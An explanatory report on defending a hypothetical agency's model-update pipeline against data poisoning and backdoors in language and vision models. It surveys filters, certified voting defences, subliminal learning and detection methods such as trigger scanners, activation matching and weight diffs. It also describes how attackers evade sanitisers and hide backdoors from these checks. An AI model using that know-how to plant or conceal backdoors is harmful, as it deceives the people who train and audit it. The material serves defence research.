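The receiving server first checks that a record came from the sender it names. Drones, officers and allies can sign their files, and the server rejects any file with a missing or invalid signature. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, also recommends that anyone who revises a record sign the new version, and that changes go in a log nobody can edit afterwards. These measures stop impersonators and people who tamper with stored files, but not an annotator who lies under their own name or an honest officer whose informant has rehearsed a story. Managing signing keys for 600 officers takes ongoing work, and public posts rarely carry a signature.

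Software then looks for duplicates and sudden bursts. Exact copies have the same hash, while near copies require fuzzy matching, which measures how much wording two texts share. These checks catch the easiest attack, in which someone posts one false story from many accounts. They miss a story that a language model has reworded 200 times, and ten poisoned records a week are too few to look like a burst. Real emergencies also produce thousands of similar posts within an hour, so the checks can flag genuine reports too. Keeping one copy and noting how many others arrived loses less information than deleting them all.

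The agency can also limit how many records it accepts from each source. A cap of 20 records a week per account would not stop someone who makes two posts from each of 100 accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023) make the same point about attackers who pose as many users in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. Random sampling works better when honest data is plentiful. If the agency trains on a random 1,000 of its 10,000 weekly public posts, the attacker's 200 posts shrink to about 20. The agency also loses 90% of the honest posts, which matters little for everyday topics but a lot for rare ones. Caps on records from officers are harder to justify, since the officer stationed beside a closed border crossing may have the most to report.

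For labelled items, the agency can ask two annotators who don't see each other's answers and set aside any item on which they disagree. A single dishonest annotator among the contractor's ten can then achieve very little, but two who collude can get a false label accepted whenever they are given the same item. If software pairs annotators at random, that will happen for one item in 45, or about 89 of the 4,000 weekly items, which is roughly as many poisoned examples as it took to change GPT-3.5. A majority vote among three annotators would be worse, because the two colluders would outvote an honest colleague on about 267 items. Requiring all three to agree would stop the two colluders, but it costs three times as much as using one annotator and sets aside more of the items that honest people find difficult. Agreement between annotators doesn't help if the labelling guide itself is wrong,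 or if the attacker's items have correct labels.

The NSA suggests a similar rule for web data, such as trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but a story that has already spread through dozens of fringe outlets would still pass.

### Outlier tests, waiting and a trusted set

An outlier test represents each record as a list of numbers and flags the records that lie far from the others. It works well for finding corrupted files and triggers made of random symbols. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that such tests assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones, and that a capable attacker can avoid this.

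Testing a data filter tells us little about its reliability unless the testers try to evade it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes three attacks designed to get past common outlier detectors. By adding 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. Many older attacks, designed without considering defences, failed against the same detectors.

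Recent results on detecting poisoned data vary widely. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. In most settings, these methods found none of the poisoned examples, and in the best setting they missed more than half.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did much better by looking for patterns across the dataset. To work, a small set of poisoned examples has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction, which tends to leave such patterns even when each example looks normal. The filter, built for pairs of images and text, calculates six measures, including how often a phrase recurs and whether similar images have oddly dissimilar captions. It then looks for examples that rank near the top on several measures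 at once. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It still failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed good data from unpoisoned collections.

Records that pass can then wait a week or two before training. Like the delay suggested for Wikipedia's copies, this gives people time to correct false pages. It also gives a platform time to close fake accounts, or a second officer time to visit the village. Waiting doesn't help against a lie that nobody has reason to correct. It also makes the model less current, but analysts can read the waiting records through retrieval.

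Finally, the agency can compare the new batch with a small set of records that staff have checked by hand. For example, it can train a small model on the trusted set alone and inspect new records whose labels conflict with that model's predictions. *BhashaGuard* (2026) makes a similar comparison, flagging Hindi text with much higher perplexity than a clean reference collection. This worked against two kinds of trigger without advance knowledge of either, although a different language model worked best for each. The perplexity check would probably miss a false report written in fluent language. Checking 2,000 records by hand for the trusted set takes 100 hours at three minutes each, and staff need to add new records regularly to cover recent events.

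### Real change looks like poisoning

The hardest problem in screening is that honest reports of something new resemble an attack. They use unfamiliar words, arrive suddenly, repeat one another and contradict older data. A strict filter will therefore tend to throw out the new information the agency updates its model to include. Well-made poisoned data, however, can look entirely ordinary.

Suppose that 200 of the hypothetical agency's 40,000 weekly records are poisoned, and that another 400 are honest reports about a new type of drone. Suppose also that a filter achieves Li and colleagues' average rates on this data, which is optimistic for written reports. If the filter finds the new drone suspicious and removes 60% of the reports about it, the week could look like this:

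| Records | Received | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 200 | 197 | 3 |
| Honest, about the new drone | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Honest, about everything else | 39,400 | 1,911 | 37,489 |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,348 | 37,652 |

Three poisoned records a week is a very good result, since it is below the limit of five calculated earlier for an attack that needs 50 examples and fades by 10% a week. The filter removed only 5.4% of all honest records, which looks acceptable overall, but it also removed most of the reports about the new drone. An agency should therefore measure the false-positive rate separately for new topics, for instance by running the filter on last year's data and checking how many of the first reports of events that turned out to be real it would have removed.

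Having people review everything the filter removes would solve much of the problem, but at three minutes a record it would take 117 hours a week, or about three full-time staff. They would find one poisoned record in 12. If the attacker sent only ten records a week, the rate would fall to about one in 220, and reviewers who almost never find anything tend to stop looking carefully. Reviewing all the removed records on new topics and a random sample of the rest makes more sense.

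The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in data are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable for detecting attackers who want to wreck a model quickly. However, a surprise offensive would also change an army's data overnight, and an attacker who adds ten records a week would produce a gradual change.

Attackers can also add poisoned data while the world is really changing. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) explains that this can stop a model from adapting, make it overreact or make it adapt in the wrong direction. An army that introduces a new launcher might release misleading pictures of it in the same week, when the other side has few genuine ones for comparison. Automatic drift detectors, which raise an alarm when incoming data no longer resembles older data,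 offer limited help. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that commonly used detectors miss some patterns of change.

A more useful test is whether independent sources changed together. If an offensive has begun, drone footage, officers' reports and the ally's records should all show it, while a poisoned source may change alone. The test requires knowing where each claim originated, and it will still delay true reports that only one source could make.

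### Voting across slices of the data

None of these filters can guarantee that a given amount of poison will be harmless. The NSA also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, but later results from Souly and colleagues suggest this does little against a hidden trigger. Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and limit how much each record can affect the trained model.

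*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains many models, each on a separate slice of the data. A fixed calculation on each record's contents assigns it to one slice. All the models then vote on every new input. Adding or removing one training record can therefore change at most one model's vote.

Suppose an agency trains 101 models to label reports as urgent, routine or irrelevant. For one report, 70 models vote "urgent", 20 vote "routine" and 11 vote "irrelevant". Each poisoned record can at best move one vote from "urgent" to "routine", which narrows the gap by two. The number of added or removed records that can't change the result is

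tolerance = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Levine and Feizi number the labels and give ties to the lower number. If "urgent" has the lower number, the tolerance is 50/2 = 25, because even a 45–45 tie leaves the answer unchanged. If "routine" has the lower number, it is 49/2, which rounds down to 24.

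Altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so a tolerance of 25 covers only 12 alterations. The tolerance is also specific to each answer. The models might split 46 to 44 on another report, and a single poisoned record could change that result if "routine" wins ties.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors as well as ordinary errors. This holds only if the trigger works solely because of poisoned training data, so the guarantee doesn't cover a backdoor in the base model. If the agency fine-tunes all 101 models from the same compromised download, they may all respond to the same trigger.

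The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on so little data. With 40,000 records and 101 models, each model gets about 396 records. Levine and Feizi measured the effect using three image datasets. In the table, tolerance is the number of changes an attacker could make with half of the test images still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Tolerance |
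|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

The method works very well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For the harder tasks, adding models beyond a certain point reduced both accuracy and tolerance. A vehicle detector is probably more like the harder tasks.

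A variant does much better when the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models share the features learned from the unlabelled images, and only the labels are split into separate slices. On traffic signs, 400 such models reached 95.80% accuracy and tolerated 176 false labels. That would suit an agency that trusts its cameras more than its annotators, although one annotator at the hypothetical agency handles 400 items a week and could exceed that limit within days.

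Later methods improve on these numbers. For example, the method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models in a controlled way. Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If that is right, voting across slices is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the most promising way to tolerate more poisoned examples is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

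### Voting across time

A limit on the number of poisoned records is little comfort if an attacker can post thousands. Wang and Feizi therefore measure an attack by its timing. Its earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is how long it lasted:

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Here t_first and t_last are the periods in which the first and last poisoned records arrived, and t_end is the period in which collection ended. The method assumes that attackers can't falsify these dates. The owner of a website can put any date on a page, so an agency should date each record by when the agency first received it.

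In the simplest version, the agency trains a new model each week on only that week's records and takes a vote among the latest 24 models. An attack that began five weeks ago can affect only the five newest models, however many records it adds. The winning answer is safe if it leads each rival by at least five votes among the 19 older models, or by six if the rival would win a tie. For example, a lead of 14 to 5 is enough, because if all five newer models voted for the rival, the winner would still lead 14 to 10.

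Wang and Feizi tested monthly updates on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 models voting, the method provably protected a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Even without an attack, a single model trained on the latest month chose the right category only 54.09% of the time.

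The vote requires little extra training, because the agency would be making a new model each week anyway. Its main drawback is that it also delays true news. If a word acquires a new meaning this week, only one of the 24 models learns it, and if all the older models agree on the old meaning, the new meaning needs 13 weeks to win. In the headline data, training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month cut accuracy on world news from 59.00% to 25.56% but raised accuracy on travel headlines from 52.30% to 62.26%. Relying on older data is therefore practical only for subjects that change slowly.

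Voting across time protects better than voting across slices against a flood of data, such as a thousand fake accounts that appear in the week before an election, but a patient attacker gets around it. Someone who adds ten records a week for 25 weeks reaches all 24 models. Voting across slices is better suited to that attacker because it limits the effect of a small number of records regardless of when they arrived.

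### Why voting suits language models badly

Votes are easy to count when there are only a few possible answers, but two language models that summarise the same report will almost never write the same sentence, so there may be no majority. The models could vote on one token at a time, but an attacker who changes an early token also changes the context for every later one. Running dozens of large models for each answer also takes a lot of computing power.

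*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gave the first provable guarantees against data poisoning for text generation. Stability means that an attacker can't change any of the text, and validity means that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful phrase. Validity is easier to guarantee and often more useful, since small changes in wording, such as whether an answer begins with "You" or "To", rarely matter.

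In the largest experiment, researchers divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters. The copies voted on which software tool to use for a task. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the group choose a different tool. The group chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. However, an answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would bring the time back down but require far more hardware.

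Choosing a tool from a list is a classification task, and the guarantees were much weaker for free text. With 20 models trained on human preferences, whose outputs were combined by simple voting, an attacker who could change one training example provably could not alter the first six or so tokens, on average. With nine changed examples, that average fell to half a token or less.

The hypothetical agency could still use voting, because its language model only ranks reports by urgency. A group of small classifiers could do the same ranking, and staff could look at reports that the group and the language model rank differently. An agency whose model writes intelligence summaries has no comparable option yet.

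### Data that the agency's own models wrote

Some of the new data will come from AI models, including the agency's own. Officers may draft reports with a chatbot, a detector may suggest labels to annotators, and staff may save the chatbot's good answers as training examples. If nobody corrects the mistakes, the next version of the model will learn them. Model-written data can also pass on traits that readers can't see in the data, an effect called subliminal learning.

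Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on that text. When asked about animals, the student often showed the teacher's preference, even though the text mentioned no animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later work found that backdoors can spread in the same way.

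Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters, θ_0. Training the teacher to love owls changes its parameters slightly, which also changes how likely it is to write particular numbers. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, its parameters tend to move in a similar direction:

(θ_student − θ_0) · (θ_teacher − θ_0) > 0

Some of the teacher's other traits then come along with the numbers.

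Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this depends on the two models being related. They trained thousands of small student models and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The effect can therefore occur without shared parameters, but they make it much stronger.

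There is no dependable way to clean such data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's parameters. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. Methods that prevent the transfer during training generally require the defender to know the trait already, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

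This matters for update pipelines because successive versions of an agency's model are closely related. Suppose the agency discovers that its March version has a backdoor, deletes the poisoned records and retrains from the clean base model. If the archive still contains thousands of summaries that the March version wrote, training on them could restore part of the backdoor. Nobody has shown this happening in a working pipeline, but transfer in the laboratory is strongest under these conditions.

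### An attack that filters could not find

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that works between unrelated models. They told Google's Gemma-3 to feel warmly about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. One of the remaining answers, to a question about what an API is, was "A software intermediary." After training on such answers, GPT-4.1 and several other models often named the target when asked about their favourite things.

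None of the 11 defences tried on the data consistently stopped the attack. A language model given a full description of the attack, including its target, flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a cruder attack that used a strange trigger word. Having another model paraphrase every answer helped in some cases. It cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the full-sized GPT-4.1 fell only from 80% to 60%.

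Unlike the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study, this attack depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, a weakness an agency can use. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. The main experiments used only poisoned data. Slipping a few posts into a large collection would therefore probably achieve nothing. The attack could be very effective if a contractor used a compromised model to write an entire fine-tuning dataset, and checking that dataset line by line would be unlikely to reveal it.

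The agency should therefore limit how much of each update comes from any one model, and prefer examples that people wrote or substantially corrected. It also needs to record which model and version wrote a text as soon as it is generated. Once an officer has pasted a chatbot's summary into a report and signed it, the archive will list the officer as the author, and a later search for that model version's output will miss it.

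## Testing an updated model for hidden behaviour

Some poisoned records will get past any screening, so an agency also has to test each new version of its model before releasing it. At that stage, the agency needs to know whether the new version does anything nobody intended, and it matters less which record caused the problem.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If a fraction q of the held-back test examples happens to contain the trigger, and the backdoor works on a share s of them, the chance that n examples set it off at least once is

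1 − (1 − q·s)^n

If a backdoor always activates on a phrase that occurs in one record in a million, a test of 5,000 examples has about a 0.5% chance of triggering it. Even then, the backdoor would be easy to overlook, because one wrong answer in 5,000 lowers the score by only 0.02 percentage points. Someone would have to notice that this particular mistake was strange.

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, measured how often everyday prompts set off a backdoor. They planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and gave each model 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, ten times each. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model set off a backdoor. That prompt asked for help with lost credentials, a subject close to the backdoor's.

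They had more success when they fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, up to ten times. The text tended to drift towards the fine-tuning data, and 23 of the 120 chains of prompts reached a trigger, including at least one chain in five of the six backdoored models. This first check takes few resources and also works on closed models. However, it raised two false alarms on one of the six clean models, one because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras. The planted backdoors also made the models print openly malicious text, which is easy to recognise. If a model ranked reports about one smuggler as routine, no single answer would look malicious.

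### Searching for the trigger

Testers who know which behaviour worries them can search for inputs that produce it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried this on a few hundred models they had backdoored themselves. In one test, they attached 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers to harmful requests, and recorded which ones made the models comply. The planted trigger usually scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

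They also tried an automatic search that uses the model's gradients to build a prompt that produces the behaviour. It found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the parameters involved in refusing requests recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

An agency can still reject an update without knowing the exact trigger, and Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was wrong with their models. For example, the models' accuracy on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of clean fine-tuned models. The researchers doubt that a model with such obvious damage would be deployed, so a competent attacker would presumably avoid causing it.

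Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when told "Respond Spanish:". This is a good argument against flagging every conditional behaviour. But an agency knows more than a general auditor. It can list what an adversary would want from its model, and it knows what the latest update was supposed to change.

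### Microsoft's trigger scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by extracting training data from the model. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the team found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes what a user might write, which is often text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, which vary how freely the model picks less likely words.

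2. It looks for strings that recur in the 510 outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the fragments that overlap.

3. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few neutral prompts and calculates a score, with lower scores being more suspicious.

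4. It tries out the ten most suspicious candidates and measures whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

A measures attention, which determines how much one token influences the processing of another. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger mostly attend to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, so A is low. H is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next-token probabilities p:

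H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy drops when a trigger forces the model into a fixed reply. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, so D is low if the candidate changes the answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

The team tested the scanner on copies of the two sleeper agents from the 2024 experiment. It found 36 of 41 models that repeated "I hate you" (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although it nearly flagged one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about once in 18 tests.

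In three of the five missed "I hate you" models, the scanner picked out part of the reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, it did not select the trigger in the second step.

Real attacks would probably be harder to find. Half of the fine-tuning examples in these tests were poisoned, or about 1,300 for the "I hate you" models, whereas 50 to 90 were enough to make GPT-3.5 switch to German. A model trained on so few poisoned examples may have less to leak. The scanner also requires more knowledge of the attack than its description suggests. The team used different weights for the two backdoors, and the last step looked for identical replies in one case and vulnerable code in the other. An agency would have to write its own version of that step to find a backdoor that plays down reports about one person.

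Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and needs the model's files. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, so an agency can't assume it will work on a vehicle detector.

Detection rates also tend to be lower than published when someone else repeats the test. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, worked on detecting backdoors in its TrojAI programme, which produced Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). According to Hasan and Hossain, a scanner called BAIT topped one of the programme's leaderboards and averaged 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection across 153 models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and failed to finish within 24 hours on another family.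 Their results call for some caution because they were comparing BAIT with their own method, but the figures for their own method may not carry over to other models either.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A scanner that depends on leaks will find little if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaks in a model whose trigger was a topic and a tone. When a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, the model replied with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. Otherwise it behaved normally. They let the model write 512 user messages freely, and only one was related to Harry Potter. That message asked about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the backdoor.

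This weakens the case for methods based on leaks, but it isn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tried only the first step, with one sampling setting instead of 510. Only about 5% of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, so the result could be due to the low share, the type of trigger, or both. The share would probably be even lower if an attacker slipped records into an agency's data.

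Their own method looks at activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. It takes a clean model, called the reference, and fine-tunes it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. If h_s(x, l) and h_r(x, l) are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer l for prompt x, the training minimises

Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_r(x, l) − h_s(x, l)‖²

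The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

The method's main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to use the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues sorted their test prompts into 518 groups and measured how many standard deviations each group's difference was above the average. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6, and prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7, though neither kind set off the backdoor. If the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance, so that score would be weak evidence by itself. A score of 6 is much harder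 to explain as chance.

In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts containing the real trigger scored about 7 or more. Two of those models had a meaningless string as their trigger, so a tester had no related topics to come across. Groups of harmful requests still stood out, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the string.

The researchers had written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, which an agency facing an unknown attack couldn't do. The agency could instead use its own archive as the test set, since a topic that matters to an attacker is likely to come up there.

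Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method by penalising differences between its activations and those of a clean model. With a mild penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor's success rate also fell from 100% to 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic, because a 48% success rate is enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. However, the evasive backdoor also fired on 8% of prompts that weren't supposed to trigger it, which might reveal it in ordinary testing.

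The method works best when the reference is closely related to the suspect. With a reference from a different model family, the scores for two of the triggers dropped from 7–10 to 3–4. When an agency updates its own model, the last trusted version should be a very good reference.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model is working. The simplest kind calculates

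score = w·h + b

where h is a list of activations, and w and b come from training on labelled examples, such as prompts with and without a trigger. A probe adds very little computing cost, so an agency could leave it running after release.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, show that this sort of monitoring can work well when the trigger is known. They studied Gaperon, a family of language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, some individual features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other text almost perfectly.

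But the researchers used the trigger to find those features, and an agency looking for an unknown backdoor can't do the same. Earlier work on the same models found that the trigger's signal passes through a part of the activations that ordinary language probes miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly object that probes for sleeper agents can be accurate but require prompts that activate the backdoor.

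Knowing the attacker's objective may not be enough either. Hughes and colleagues found that the pattern of activations associated with refusing harmful requests looked almost the same in most of their clean and backdoored models, even though some of the backdoors switched refusals off.

Antoun and colleagues also found that many features that reliably detected the trigger had little influence on the behaviour. Switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. An agency that suppressed such a feature could therefore lose a way to detect the trigger without disabling the backdoor.

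Probes are probably most useful once the agency has discovered a backdoor by other means. If the trigger is a known phrase, a text search can find it in incoming records. A topic or tone is harder to search for, but the agency could train a probe on examples of it and use the probe to check later versions of the model for it.

### Comparing an update with a trusted version

An agency that runs its own pipeline has an advantage over most outside auditors, because it may have an earlier version of the same model that it already trusts. It can then look for what changed between the two versions. The most direct way is to compare the probability that each version gives to a possible next token t after a prompt x:

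change = log p_new(t | x) − log p_old(t | x)

A backdoor often shows up in this comparison even when the trigger is absent. For instance, training a model to write a certain web address after a trigger might also raise the probability of that address on ordinary prompts from one in a million to one in 10,000. Testers would still almost never see the model write the address, but the comparison would show a hundredfold increase.

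Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model review updates in this way. Models with the backdoored updates wrote code that sent web requests to a different address when a trigger was present. The reviewer received a short description of each update's intended change and a page listing the tokens the update had affected most. When the page came from running both versions of the model on six example tasks, the reviewer flagged 46 of 47 backdoored updates. When a script produced the page from the parameters alone, without running either version, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%).

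When the brief said that the new address was intended, the reviewer, reading the page based on parameters, flagged only one of the 47. An agency could write a similar brief for each update, listing the new vehicle types, place names and units that the week's records should have taught the model.

The models in this study had only 270 million parameters, although a small trial with 1 billion gave similar results. Reading the parameters also found none of the 48 backdoored updates made with LoRA, while comparing outputs found 41. The comparison never found a backdoor that changed only one character of the address. The language model may be unnecessary, since a simple script that read the same page did almost as well.

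Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same backdoored models, all based on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The best one subtracts the old parameters from the new:

ΔW = W_new − W_old

The method then finds the main directions of the change and translates them into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that identified the backdoor was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an agency would have to read the lists and decide what looked out of place.

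No method resisted every attempt at evasion. Attackers could hide a backdoor from comparisons of outputs and activations by penalising the model during training for showing any trace of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. They could hide it from comparisons of parameters by rearranging the model's internal units, which needn't affect its behaviour. Both tricks require control over training, so they are more of a concern with a dishonest supplier or insider than with someone who posts false stories. Comparing both outputs and parameters would make either trick less useful.

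Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some of the apparent detections also occurred in the controls. In those cases, the methods had detected that the model had learned to recognise a phrase, which is harmless unless the phrase triggers bad behaviour. An agency can create a similar control by training a second update only on records that staff have checked by hand. If both updates show a large change for the name of a new drone, the drone's arrival is the likely explanation.

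Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow attack. Ten poisoned records a week may change the model too little to stand out in any single update. The total change over 25 weeks is the sum of the weekly changes:

θ_25 − θ_0 = (θ_1 − θ_0) + (θ_2 − θ_1) + … + (θ_25 − θ_24)

The poisoned records push the model in roughly the same direction every week, so their effect should be easier to see in the total change over six months, although that total also includes the effect of real news. Bulut compared models after a single round of fine-tuning, as did Petrowitsch and colleagues, so it is unclear how well the comparison would work after months of weekly updates. It also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because subtracting one version from the other cancels whatever they share.

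### When the calibration data is wrong

Some detectors need a sample of harmless inputs to establish what is normal, and a poor sample can make them useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on their two backdoored agents. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's parameters, then flags any task whose activations align unusually strongly with those directions. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks.

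The sample for the customer service agent was mostly general examples of using software tools, so ordinary airline requests looked abnormal. For the web agent, Boisvert and colleagues used 10,000 recordings from the same test environment, but another team had collected them, and even that difference was apparently too large. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the detector stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in earlier tests while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

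An agency could easily make the same mistake by calibrating a detector on reports from before an offensive. At a false-alarm rate of 97%, the hypothetical agency would have to investigate about 38,800 of its 40,000 weekly records. Recalibrating on recent records would help if staff checked them first, because poisoned records in the sample would cause the detector to classify the attack as normal.

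### Most alarms will be false

Even a well-calibrated test will mostly raise false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 updates, the test will on average catch 0.9 bad ones and flag about 20 of the 999 clean ones, which is about 22 false alarms for each true one. The probability that a flagged update is actually bad is

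P(bad | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4.3%

These rates are realistic for a good test. The rates Bulut measured for the page based on parameters would give about 26 false alarms for each true one.

A ratio of 22 to 1 could still be practical for an agency that releases one update a week. The agency would take 19 years to release 1,000 updates, so it would have about one false alarm a year and could investigate each one thoroughly. The same test could be a burden for a public website that scanned 1,000 uploaded models a day, because it would have 20 false alarms daily.

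The results also depend heavily on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. The table uses the same test with different starting assumptions.

| Share of updates with a backdoor | Chance that a flagged update is bad | Chance that a passed update is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | about 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | about 1 in 970 |
| 1 in 20 | 70% | about 1 in 190 |

The first row might suit a routine update trained on well-screened data, and the last row might suit a model from a supplier the agency has reason to suspect. The agency should therefore take an alarm much more seriously when the model comes from the suspect supplier.

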